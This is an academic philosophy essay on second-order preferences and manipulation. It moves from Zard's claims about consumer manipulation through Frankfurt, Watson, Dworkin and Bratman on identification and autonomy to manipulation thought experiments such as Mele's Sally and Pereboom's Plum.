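# Second-order preferences and the manipulation of what people want

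## Second-order preferences and the claim that others can exploit them

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. A smoker who would rather not crave cigarettes has one, and so does an idle person who wishes work appealed to them more. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people criticise and restrain themselves. Legal writers on advertising also use it, and they worry that other people could exploit how a person ranks their own wants.

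The legal scholar Lex Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, describes somebody at a desk who wants to fill a water bottle because they are thirsty, keep working until they reach their writing goal, and be outside enjoying some rare sunlight. Zard writes that entirely rational people would rank such desires by self-interest. In actual people, Zard calls the ordering "rarely fully conscious and always fluid" and adds that others can exploit the fluidity. Although the article is about online advertising, this claim is about people in general.

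In the example, the thirst, the wish to write and the wish for sun are first-order desires, meaning desires for something other than one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who introduced the term in 1971, defined it more narrowly, as a desire to do something, in wording quoted in Pomona College's notes on the paper. A preference favours one thing over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) makes the same distinction between preferring and merely desiring. Preferring another hour of writing to an hour outside involves a comparison, which being thirsty does not. When first-order desires compete, as the wishes for writing and sun do here, the order in which a person puts them is their priority ranking.

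A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. For example, the writer might wish they were not tempted by the sunshine. A second-order preference is a preference for having one preference or priority ranking rather than another. The writer might prefer to be someone who puts writing before sunshine, whichever they would pick this afternoon.

### Four claims in one remark

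Zard's remark contains four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

1. People order their desires.
2. They are rarely fully conscious of the order.
3. The order is always fluid.
4. Other people can exploit this.

Economists commonly assume that people rank their desires completely, but a ranking can have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in daily life people neither have nor need complete rankings: someone choosing among five objects who knows which one they like best has no reason to rank the other four. In some cases, the person has an order that they could discover by reflecting. Other gaps could be filled in several ways, with nothing to determine which. A few may never be filled, as when a person cannot say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

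The gaps matter for the claim about consciousness. If the writer has a settled order of preferences but cannot report it, the writer lacks self-knowledge. But some researchers hold that people construct an overall preference when asked for it, partly from the wording and setting of the question. If so, the writer may have no earlier order to be unconscious of, and an influencer who reaches the writer first would be helping to form a preference rather than changing an existing one.

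"Always fluid" is the strongest wording of the four. The plainer term, instability, covers changes with context, changes over time and changes under somebody's influence, which can occur separately. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing are compatible with stable preferences, because what changes is people's information, prices and income. The encyclopedia entry gives reasons to doubt that this covers every case, including the way appetites follow blood sugar and hormones, and the common experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures. These examples seem enough to show that preferences change, but they don't show that preferences are always fluid, since a taste that differs between the ages of eight and forty may have stayed the same for decades in between.

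Others can exploit an unstable ranking only if they can predict which way it will move. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999), a law review article that Zard cites, argues that people depart from rational choice in systematic ways, so whoever controls the setting of a choice can anticipate the departure and profit from it. Zard writes that others *can* exploit the fluidity of preferences, but Hanson and Kysar go further and argue that manufacturers *will*, because the market rewards it. Lack of awareness makes the influence harder to notice and so harder to resist, but it is not what makes a ranking movable.

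### Two readings of "an order of desires"

Let W stand for another hour of writing and S for an hour in the sun, and read the sign ≻ as "over". The writer's priority ranking might be

W ≻ S

which compares two activities. It is a first-order attitude, however carefully the writer arrived at it. A second-order preference has a different form:

(W ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ W)

The writer compares two states of their own mind, putting writing first and putting the sun first, and prefers to be in the former.

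What a person prefers doesn't determine what they want to prefer, or the reverse. A writer can prefer sitting in the sun to writing and wish they didn't, which is the ordinary experience of temptation. Another might prefer writing but wish they could enjoy an afternoon off. Many people presumably have a preference without any view about whether it is a good one to have.

Zard's passage conflates ranking one's wants with having preferences about them. It starts with a person sorting several wants by priority, then calls the resulting ranking "second-order preferences". But ranking two wants is different from wanting to rank them that way. The mistake is easy to make because, if the want for water is one preference and the want for sun is another, a ranking of them naturally sounds like a preference about preferences.

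The research behind the passage also concerns first-order preferences. Zard cites the page where Hanson and Kysar begin their review of how preferences vary with context. In one study they describe there, Russell Korobkin asked first-year law students to advise a shipping company in a contract negotiation. Some students read that the law made the company fully liable for losses unless the contract stated otherwise. They recommended paying at most $4.46 a package to limit that liability. Others read that the law limited the liability by default, and they recommended demanding at least $6.96 a package to accept full liability. Because the liability at stake was the same in both versions, the study is good evidence that the way people rank money against risk can shift with the status quo. It provides no evidence about how the students wished to rank them, or whether that wish would also have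 shifted.

So the two readings need separate evidence. A person's ranking of snacks may change with every shop window they pass, while their wish to care less about snacks stays the same for twenty years. That steady wish may even be why the changes bother them.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers still argue over the definition of manipulation, but a working description is influence that is neither force nor threat nor rational persuasion, and that people usually find objectionable. Suppose a friend wants the writer to come out for a walk. Dragging the writer out of the chair is force. Promising to tell the writer's editor about the late draft unless the writer comes along is a threat. Pointing out, truthfully, that rain is due tomorrow and the deadline is a week away is rational persuasion. If the friend sulks until the writer feels guilty enough to go, most people would call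 it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips among the tactics commonly called manipulation, along with nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgment.

The words "usually find objectionable" are needed because some influences work partly by non-rational means without being obviously manipulative. Dressing smartly for an interview gives the interviewer very little evidence about what the applicant is like from day to day, and a graphic picture of the dangers of smoking may tell a smoker nothing new. The boundary between manipulation and threats is also blurry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a case from medical ethics in which a doctor neither coerces nor persuades a patient. The patient is told that refusing a drug would upset the doctor, and takes it to stay on good terms while still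 not convinced that it is the best course.

Zard's own definition is narrower. Manipulation has to be intentional and successful, and some aspect of it has to stay hidden from the target, whether the influencer meant to hide it or did not care. Sulking looks like a counterexample because it is obvious, but Zard answers that the influence can be in plain view as long as the way it works on the target's weak spot is hidden. The definition therefore depends heavily on the claim about consciousness. A writer who knows how sulking works on them and goes for the walk anyway would not count as manipulated.

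### Four things an influencer can change

Zard classifies influence by whether the influencer changes the target's options or the target's understanding of them, and by whether the target still has an acceptable choice afterwards. In this scheme, incentives and coercion both change the options, but only incentives leave an acceptable choice. Persuasion by reasons and manipulation both change the target's understanding, but manipulation leaves no acceptable choice.

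The scheme helps distinguish manipulation from coercion, but "understanding" is too coarse a category for questions about desires. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes three levers inside a person, belief, desire and emotion, and distinguishes them from changes to the person's circumstances. He compares changing the circumstances to herding cattle, and working the levers to riding a horse. Emotion can be a way to influence how a person ranks their priorities. In one of Noggle's cases, Hansel sulks so that Gretel, out of sympathy, gives his taste in restaurants more weight than it deserves when it is her turn to choose. Desire has to be split into the priority ranking and second-order preferences. Together with options and beliefs, these make four targets.

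The friend who wants company could try to change any of them. Hiding the laptop charger changes the writer's options but not what the writer wants. A false report that it will rain all week changes a belief. The writer would still put the draft ahead of an ordinary sunny hour, but now believes this is the last one for a week. Preferences that depend on beliefs often shift this way. For example, a person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may well stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, without caring any less about their teeth.

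If the friend keeps talking about the warm grass until the writer would rather sit in the sun than work on the draft, the friend has changed the writer's priority ranking without giving any new information. Changing the writer's second-order preferences would probably take longer. Over some months, the friend might tease the writer into seeing ambition as a defect, until the writer would rather be a person who puts sunshine first. The ranking could take longer to change, so for a while the writer might still prefer to write and be ashamed of it.

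One way to tell these apart is by what would undo them. If the friend returns the charger or shows the writer the real forecast, the writer goes back to work, but neither step reverses a changed ranking. A writer who still wishes to put work first has a reason to resist that change, perhaps by working somewhere the friend cannot find them. The writer loses that reason if this second-order preference changes too.

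Somebody who sees only that the writer went for a walk cannot tell which of the four the friend changed, and much of the available evidence has this problem. Commercial practice shows that companies try to influence people and that behaviour sometimes follows, but a purchase is compatible with a change in any of the four. Experiments can separate them better because the experimenter can hold options and information fixed, though a shift that lasts an hour in a laboratory may not last a week outside it. Second-order preferences show up mainly in what people say about themselves and in the steps they take against their own desires, so surveys and field studies are hard to do without, although surveys depend on the same self-knowledge that Zard doubts. Philosophical analysis and formal models can establish what follows from given assumptions, such as whether a person with an unstable ranking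 must lose anything by it, but not how common such rankings are. Moral argument can address whether changing another person's wants wrongs them, but not how often it happens.

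## Philosophy of action: desires about desires

A writer who wishes the sunshine tempted them less has two conflicting desires, one to enjoy the sun and one to stop wanting to. Both desires are the writer's own, yet most people would say that a friend who keeps talking about the warm grass is working against the writer. That judgment assumes that the second desire better reflects what the writer really wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* explains why this is puzzling. People who act have, in some sense, deferred to themselves about what to do, so it is hard to see how their own behaviour could escape their control.

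Most later answers start from Frankfurt's 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Animals have desires and make choices, and some even appear to deliberate, but they seem to lack the ability to want to have different desires.

### From desires to the will

Frankfurt begins by observing that we learn little from hearing that someone wants to do something. This can be true of a person who feels nothing at the prospect, who doesn't know that they want it, or who would rather die than do it, and the desire may or may not lead to action. Frankfurt therefore uses "will" only for an effective desire, one that moves a person all the way to action or would do so if the occasion arose. A will in this sense differs from an intention. A writer may firmly intend to work until six but go out at four because a desire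 for sun proves stronger, and that desire is then the writer's will.

Frankfurt explains second-order desires by imagining a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks it would help to know what their craving is like. The physician wants to want the drug. A real craving would incline the physician to take it, but the physician may have no wish to take it now or later, and might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving begins. So a person can want to have a desire without already having it or wanting to act on it.

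A second-order volition is the further wish that a particular desire be one's will. In Frankfurt's example, which is close to Zard's, somebody wants to be motivated by the desire to concentrate on their work. Frankfurt argues that this person must already want to concentrate, because nobody can coherently want a desire to move them to act if they lack it altogether. They get their wish only if they act on that desire when it conflicts with others. If they drift outside instead, they still want to concentrate, but that desire isn't their will.

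### The wanton and the three addicts

Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions, not second-order desires in general, are essential to being a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". Very young children and all non-human animals that have desires are wantons, and adults act wantonly more or less often. A wanton may put off a pleasure or reason about the best way to get it, but it never cares which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt therefore argues that the ability to reason doesn't make someone a person, although nobody could reflect on their own will without it.

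Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two imagined addicts who have the same physiological addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and tries everything to resist. This addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to be the one they act on. The wanton addict may also have both desires, but has no preference about which prevails. Since the craving, the conflict and the behaviour can all be the same, the difference has to be the unwilling addict's second-order volition. Frankfurt says that by forming it, the unwilling addict identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire for the drug. This is how he makes sense of an addict's complaint that a force other than their own drives them to the drug, even though the craving is theirs.

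Frankfurt then defines freedom of the will by analogy with freedom of action. Acting freely is roughly doing what one wants to do, and having a free will is having the will one wants to have. The unwilling addict lacks free will, and so does the wanton, who has no view about what their will should be.

Another addict is delighted with the addiction and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. This willing addict's will isn't free either, because the craving would lead the addict to take the drug whatever the addict thought of it. But Frankfurt argues that the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. The desire is effective both because of the addict's physiology and because the addict wants it to be. Frankfurt uses this case to show that responsibility doesn't depend on whether a person could have had a different will.

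The unwilling addict also shows how a second-order volition differs from a second-order preference as the previous section defined it. This addict may already rank abstaining above the drug, and be glad to rank them that way, but still take the drug because the ranking doesn't control the action. An influencer could exploit this without changing any of the addict's rankings, for instance by leaving the drug on the table.

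### Dworkin on where the endorsement came from

In the 1971 essay, Frankfurt puts no condition on how people acquire their second-order volitions, and accepts that they may form them capriciously and without serious thought. This leaves a large gap for anyone worried about influence. If the friend's months of teasing have worked, so that the writer now despises ambition, wants the desire for sun to win and acts on it, the writer goes outside freely by Frankfurt's test.

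Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy resembles Frankfurt's but also addresses this case. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and assimilate those influences to themselves. The process of identification must also meet certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, calls these two conditions authenticity and procedural independence. The second excludes influences that make the process of identification, in Dworkin's words, "in some way alien to the individual".

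So Dworkin can ask how the writer came to despise ambition. Whether the teasing counts against the writer's autonomy then depends on what counts as "alien". The word is little help here, because the theory is supposed to explain which parts of a person's psychology are their own. Teasing has probably shaped most people's values at some age. Vice argues that a person could meet both conditions and still fall short of autonomy. The hardest cases for Dworkin are those where a manipulator implants both the desire and the endorsement of it.

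### One more desire

The philosopher Gary Watson (1975) attacked the hierarchy itself in *Free Agency*, pointing out that a second-order volition is just another desire and that adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". Our writer wants sun, wants to write, and wants the desire to write to win. The last desire is "higher" only in the sense that its object is another desire, which gives the writer no reason to side with it. People could even be wantons about their second-order desires and not care which of those won.

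Frankfurt could answer that the writer also endorses the second-order volition, but then something would have to endorse that endorsement, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this regress objection in the 1971 essay, conceding that the series of higher desires has no theoretical limit and that someone who kept forming them would never identify with any desire. Frankfurt replies that a person can stop without being arbitrary. When people identify decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. For example, someone who wants without reservation to be motivated by their work can fairly refuse to discuss whether they want to have that second-order desire.

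Watson thought this reply either lame or fatal to the theory. If "decisive" only means that the person declines to go to a higher order, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment is what makes a desire one's own, the orders of desire are unnecessary, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds the reply makeshift, and adds that a commitment that ends all further questions seems to rule out the free and critical reflection on one's desires that Frankfurt wanted to allow.

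Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the result, then check the check, and so on indefinitely. It would be arbitrary to stop because they are tired, but not because they are confident that every further check would agree. However, the comparison leads me to think of the total as fixed in advance, and it isn't obvious what a commitment to writing would be correct about. The comparison seems to help more with the regress than with Watson's original complaint about authority.

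Dworkin's constraints suggest a different way to stop the regress, which is to ask how an endorsement arose instead of what endorses it. On this basis, *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt and Bratman as "structural" theorists and Dworkin as a "procedural" one. It argues that both types of theory treat autonomy as a metaphysical fact about a person, and so fail to accommodate the practice in which people claim autonomy, others dispute it, and somebody has to settle the matter.

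### Values instead of higher desires

Watson himself proposes that wanting something and valuing it are different, and that people act unfreely when their wants override their values. Sometimes they see no value in what they want, not even a little that other considerations outweigh. Watson describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash the opponent's face with the racquet. More often, people do value what they want, but less than the strength of the want would suggest. The writer's afternoon in the sun is presumably an example.

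For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in a calm moment and without deceiving themselves, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Combined with beliefs about the facts, these values produce a judgment about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls this the valuational system and contrasts it with the motivational system, which is whatever moves the person to act. The two mostly overlap, since someone who was never inclined to act on a supposed value would hardly count as holding it.

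Watson's answer to the question of authority is that people can disown one of their values only from the standpoint of others they keep. Anyone who disowned all of them would have no standpoint from which to judge. Watson also thinks that Frankfurt gets the order of practical thought wrong, because people usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. If the writer concludes that the draft matters more than an afternoon in the sun, they will want their desire to write to prevail for the same reasons. This second-order volition is real, but it follows from a judgment about the activities themselves.

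*Verdictive Organization of Desire* takes a good reply for Frankfurt from his 1987 work. Parents care more about their own children than about other people's without believing that their own are more valuable. The paper adds its author's own example of caring more about philosophy than about physics or sculpture without thinking philosophy the worthier pursuit. In the same way, the writer might believe that nursing does more good than novels and still want the novel to be what motivates them. Watson's definition can partly accommodate this, since a life can be fulfilling for one person and not for another. But the more it accommodates, the harder it becomes to distinguish Watson's values from whatever a person happens to care about.

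### Being satisfied with one's desires

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt changed the account in a way that answers the regress more directly. He proposed that people identify with a desire when they have a higher-order desire in its favour and are satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction here is the absence of any restlessness or inclination to change one's condition, rather than a further attitude such as approval. Since an absence isn't a desire, nothing needs to endorse it, and the regress ends.

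Frankfurt held that satisfaction requires no mental act. People needn't decide to leave things as they are or judge that a change would be for the worse. They just have no interest in changing anything. He added that this lack of interest should come from the person's understanding of their own state of mind, which is a much weaker demand than deliberate reflection but still rules out a creature that never noticed its desires.

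An absence of restlessness can come from exhaustion or low mood, though, as well as from contentment. If the friend keeps at it until the writer is too worn down to care about the draft, the writer may end up satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, and the new ranking will count as the writer's own. The requirement of understanding gives Frankfurt some defence, but tired people often understand their condition quite well. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* gives a more sympathetic reading, on which Frankfurt was mainly concerned that people should not be passive in how they care about things, and critics who look for ethical foundations have missed this. If anything, this reading makes the problem of tiredness more pressing, because someone worn down is clearly passive.

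Frankfurt later defended wholeheartedness, the absence of ambivalence, as an ideal. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, argues against this ideal with cases in which ambivalence contributes to a person's wellbeing. The objection also matters for influence, because a writer who is ambivalent about ambition may be better able to notice what the friend is doing than one whom the friend has fully won over.

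### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman accepts Watson's point that adding higher-order desires gives none of them authority. He relies instead on a different kind of mental state, the self-governing policy, which is a general intention about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. The writer, for example, might have a policy of giving the weather no weight on working mornings. Bratman developed the proposal in essays published between 2000 and 2005, and the review of *Structures of Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains it.

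Bratman's argument for the authority of such policies starts from John Locke's approach to personal identity, on which connections between mental states make someone the same person over time. Remembering a holiday connects a person with their past because they remember being there themselves. Planning to finish a chapter on Friday connects them with their future because the plan refers to the same person carrying it out later. A belief or desire can last just as long without referring to the person's past or future. Policies therefore help connect a single person's life over time, and Bratman concludes that when a policy controls a desire, the person is in control of it.

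The reviewer has doubts about how this would work. Someone with a policy of giving no weight to their own desire for revenge may still reason from the thought that revenge is justified, rather than from the fact that they want it, and it isn't clear why a policy about the desire should block that thought. Similarly, the writer looking out of the window may never think about their own desire, only about how lovely the afternoon is and how few of them are left this year, which are the thoughts the friend would encourage.

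Ordinary plans raise a problem too. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, points out that an unwilling addict can plan, and might save money for the drug and keep to the arrangement for months. The addict's intentions would then be stable although the action was not properly the addict's own. Bratman has always granted that some intentions aren't the agent's own, since people can form them out of weakness and feel alienated from what they then do. A plan to buy drugs on Friday is also not a policy about what to count as a reason. But if that is the reply to Hinchman, stability isn't enough to make an intention one's own.

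In later work Bratman turned to what it takes to govern oneself over time. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, returns to Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. In Bratman's version, he decides to stay, then decides to fight instead. He thinks the two values can't be compared, so each decision rests on something he values, and he governs himself at both moments. Yet by switching he governs himself less over time than he would by sticking to his first decision. Bratman contrasts him with a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law because of new information. That student still has the larger plan of earning a law degree, and sticking with criminal law would be mere stubbornness.

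These cases help in judging Zard's claim that people's priorities are "always fluid". The law student's priorities change, but the student stays in charge of them. Sartre's young man loses some self-governance through a change that nobody else caused. How much a ranking moves is therefore a poor guide to whether the person has lost control of it. One also has to know why it moved and which larger plans stayed in place.

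### Huckleberry Finn

All of these accounts favour the desire that a person endorses, values or has made a policy of following, but sometimes the rejected desire is the better guide. The best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that this is wrong and sets out to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, lies to protect Jim, and then reproaches himself for weakness. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) that Huck deserves praise. A theory that identifies Huck with his conscience would have to treat his sympathy for Jim as an outside force, like the unwilling addict's craving. Arpaly and Schroeder propose looking instead at how well a motive fits the rest of someone's character, and Huck's sympathy fits very well.

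Frankfurt's defenders can reply that the theory was never about which desire is better. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions needn't express a moral view, and that they count as evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Huck's sympathy can then be admirable even though he doesn't identify with it. This reply saves the theory, but it weakens the hope that endorsement would show which desires deserve protection from other people.

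Watson has a more interesting reply, which is that aversions that come only from upbringing are not values, even when people express them in moral language and feel guilty for ignoring them. Watson's example is a person who grew up thinking divorce always wrong and still recoils from it after ceasing to see any justification for staying married. Perhaps Huck's conscience is like this. But Huck still believes what he grew up with, and would probably defend it if asked in a cool moment.

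*Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* suggests that asking what makes a desire someone's own is the wrong way to explain autonomy. It argues that a desire can be someone's own without being one the person would need in order to be autonomous, and that an account of autonomy should focus on the desires a person would need. It also objects that the hierarchical view doesn't extend to beliefs as it should, since endorsing a belief at a higher level doesn't seem to be what makes it one's own.

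Huck's case shows that a manipulator can use a second-order preference. A slave-catcher who understood Huck would appeal to his wish to be a boy who does as he ought. Someone selling diet pills can similarly appeal to a customer's wish to have less appetite. Asking bystanders which desire is the real one may not help, if Joshua Knobe is right that people's answers tend to follow their own moral views.

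### Must endorsement be conscious, and must it last?

Most of these accounts don't require endorsement to be conscious, so Zard's remark that people are "rarely fully conscious" of how they order their desires doesn't undermine them. Frankfurt allowed in 1971 that desires of either order may be unconscious and that people can be mistaken about them. People may also act in line with their second-order volitions without effort or forethought, as when someone who wants to be kind is kind by nature. Satisfaction requires even less, because it involves no act. Bratman holds that people can step back and examine their motives but needn't do so every time they act autonomously.

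Watson asks for more. A person must be able to state their values in a cool moment, though they needn't have them in mind at the time. Watson admits that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with an articulate conception of the good, and settles for aims and principles that they are willing to defend. Dworkin's requirement of critical reflection is the most demanding. If people seldom reflect on their motives, they seldom meet this requirement, and many of their ordinary choices fall short of autonomy even when no one has tried to influence them.

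Frankfurt's 1971 account doesn't require second-order volitions to last. Satisfaction is stable only in that the person has no inclination of their own to change, and they might not resist one that somebody else supplied. Watson's values are supposed to last longer, but he also describes desires that temporarily "colour" a person's evaluations. While such a desire lasts, its object seems worth having, and afterwards the person regrets having thought so. An influencer who could produce such a desire at the right moment could make a sale while it lasted, without changing the person's values.

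Bratman's policies should be harder to change than passing second-order desires, because part of what a policy does is settle a question in advance. If the writer reconsidered whether to work every time the sun came out, we would doubt that they had a policy about it. But this is partly a point about what we call a policy, and people's actual resolutions may not be so stable. A durable policy also does not always protect against manipulation, because the policy itself can result from it. If the friend persuades the writer to adopt a policy of never working on sunny days, the friend no longer has to persuade them each time.

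It is hard to say what would show that someone has a second-order desire. Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, draws on Daniel Dennett's argument that competing descriptions of a person's mind can fit the same behaviour. A smoker who throws away a full packet may want not to want cigarettes, or may only want to avoid lung cancer and expect to smoke whatever is in the house. Wakeman adds that asking the smoker may not settle it, because psychological research suggests that people lack introspective access to their own mental processes. Frankfurt's three addicts do not help either, because he invented them, and his 1971 essay does not estimate how many real addicts resemble each one or how firmly they hold their second-order volitions.

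## Thought experiments in which the manipulator also changes what the person endorses

Frankfurt's unwilling addict objects to the craving. Suppose somebody had secretly given the addict both the craving and a wholehearted wish to act on it. The addict would not object and, by Frankfurt's test, would take the drug freely. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, makes the general point that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is autonomous, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced those desires too. Watson's account, based on values, and Bratman's, based on policies, face the same problem, since anyone able to implant an endorsement could presumably implant values and policies too.

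Oddly, this implies that thorough manipulation would leave its victim freer than partial manipulation. A writer who gives in to the friend while wishing not to would be acting unfreely, but would be acting freely once the friend had removed that wish too.

Philosophers have invented cases to test whether this is believable, mostly in a debate about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true. Their critics try to describe a manipulated person who meets the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility but still seems not to be responsible.

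### Robert, Sally and Plum

One early case comes from Michael Slote's *Understanding Free Will* (1980). Robert can't decide between two conflicting desires. A hypnotist puts him in a trance and gives him a second-order volition in favour of one. Robert acts on that desire and never suspects where his new decisiveness came from.

The hypnotist leaves both of Robert's first-order desires alone and adds only the endorsement. A purely structural theory, which looks only at how a person's attitudes fit together at the time, implies that Robert acts of his own free will. Slote relies on the reaction that he doesn't, because the hypnotist made up his mind for him. In lecture notes on Frankfurt, the philosopher Richard Holton describes cases of hypnosis that are easier for the theory to explain. If a hypnotist implants a desire that you want not to have, you act on it unfreely. If you paid the hypnotist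 to stop you wanting cigarettes, you presumably still act freely. The theory can explain both cases because it can judge your freedom by your second-order volitions, which the hypnotist hasn't changed, as Robert's hypnotist has.

The reaction to Robert may be weak, since he already wanted to do what he did and might have picked it by tossing a coin. Alfred Mele's cases of Chuck and Sally, from a 2019 book, are much more drastic. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, a 2024 survey by De Marco and Cyr, quotes them at length. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but wasn't wholehearted about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted, and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man.

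When Sally goes to bed, she is one of the kindest people on Earth, and her values rule out any desire to do anyone serious harm. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases the values that compete with Chuck's and implants his, but leaves her memory intact. She is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George, but on reflection she finds that the desire fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason not to kill him if she can get away with it, and she does so that afternoon.

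The psychologists have replaced most of what Sally cares about, including whatever would have made her reject the desire, so a structural theory has to treat her like Chuck. Mele expects readers to judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally isn't. Because the two are so alike when they kill, Mele concludes that the difference in responsibility comes from their histories.

Derk Pereboom's Professor Plum undergoes a much smaller change. Just before Plum starts to think about his situation, neuroscientists press a button that remotely stimulates his brain and makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. As a result, he decides to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done. Pereboom stipulates that the decision conforms to Plum's higher-order attitudes and comes from a process that responds to reasons. A structural theory therefore implies that Plum is responsible. Pereboom relies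 on readers' reaction that Plum clearly isn't responsible, because other people produced his decision by pressing a button.

Pereboom then tries to extend that reaction to everyone. In a second case the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, in a third he grows up in a society that makes him egoistic, and in a fourth he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so if Plum is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the fourth. The first case is less useful than Sally's for understanding second-order preferences, because the neuroscientists need only bias one episode of reasoning and can leave Plum's standing values unchanged. But it is closer in scale to real influence, which often aims at a single decision.

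### Accepting the result

Frankfurt accepted that people like Sally are responsible. In a 2002 reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* quotes, he wrote that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character and that the person would then be morally responsible for the choices it led to. He reasoned that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether these are natural forces or another person's designs. On this view responsibility is a "snapshot" property like weight, which does not depend on how an object came to have it. Being a sunburn does depend on history, because the sun must have caused the burn.

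This is hard to believe of Sally on the afternoon of the killing. It is easier to believe if she lives with her new character for twenty years and keeps killing, since few people would excuse her for ever. Michael McKenna points to real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, as some new parents and religious converts report. We usually think a new father's devotion to his baby is his own. McKenna also works through Pereboom's chain of cases in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum of the fourth case. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and so should be undecided about him. If neighbouring cases really are alike, that person should be undecided about the first Plum too.

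Others qualify the result to make it easier to accept. McKenna has suggested that Sally is fully responsible for the killing but not for the character it came from, and so has less to answer for than Chuck. John Martin Fischer thinks our reaction to such cases is about autonomy, which responsibility doesn't require. This seems right about at least part of the reaction, but Frankfurt can't use it, because he had written in an earlier essay that how autonomous a choice is doesn't depend on how the conditions that led to it arose. If we grant that Sally has lost her autonomy, we give up the claim that endorsement is enough to make a desire one's own.

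Bratman's account offers more of a response to Sally's case than Frankfurt's does. On Bratman's account, a policy's authority depends on connections across a person's life, and the psychologists cut those connections when they erased Sally's old commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this response doesn't help with Pereboom's second case, in which the manipulators could include a lifetime of connected plans in the program.

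### Where the desire came from

Mele instead sets a condition on the desire's history. On theories like his, people are not responsible for what they do from attitudes they acquired in a way that bypassed their capacities to assess, endorse and sustain their values, at least if the change was large. Sally had no chance to use these capacities because she was asleep, while Chuck used his to make himself worse.

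This explanation of the contrast seems right, and it doesn't depend on our horror at murder. Mele also imagines the reverse case, in which manipulators make Chuck as sweet as Sally was and he spends the next day on charitable deeds. Many readers would give him no credit for them. Some philosophers, including Dana Nelkin, disagree, because Chuck can now do the right thing for the right reasons. But anyone who withholds credit is presumably responding to how he came by his values, since the values themselves are good.

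John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) uses a different historical test. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their reflection must be minimally rational, uninhibited and free of self-deception. This test and Mele's can give different results for Robert. The trance bypassed his capacities, which counts against his autonomy on Mele's test. But if Robert was miserable with indecision, he might have been glad of the hypnotist's help had he known about it, and then he could pass Christman's test. For Sally, the answer depends on when we ask. Kind Sally would have resisted fiercely, while the Sally who wakes up may be pleased with the change. Christman presumably means us to ask the Sally who is undergoing the change, but she stops being kind during the night.

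Hyun's definition requires authentic values to have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. This rules out Sally's new values, but we can't use it to identify manipulative influences, because we have to know which ones are manipulative before we can apply it. Bypassing is a more useful criterion because we don't have to decide whether a change was manipulation before asking whether the person had a chance to assess it.

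Historical theorists also disagree about how much history responsibility requires. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) asks whether responsible people must have a certain kind of history or need only lack the wrong kind. The test case is a fully formed adult who came into existence a moment ago and has never done anything. This adult might be responsible for a first action if lacking the wrong kind of history is enough, but not if a certain kind of history is required.

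The standard problem for bypassing theories is Ernie, another of Mele's cases. The goddess Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She creates the zygote that will grow into Ernie because she knows he will do what she wants thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, and nothing bypasses his capacities, because Diana finished her work before he had any. Yet many people think he is less responsible than Bernie, an exact duplicate who grew from an ordinary zygote. The case is a serious problem for a general theory of responsibility. It is much less serious for a theory about changing what people want, because Diana never changes Ernie's wants and he has no earlier self whose wishes she overrode.

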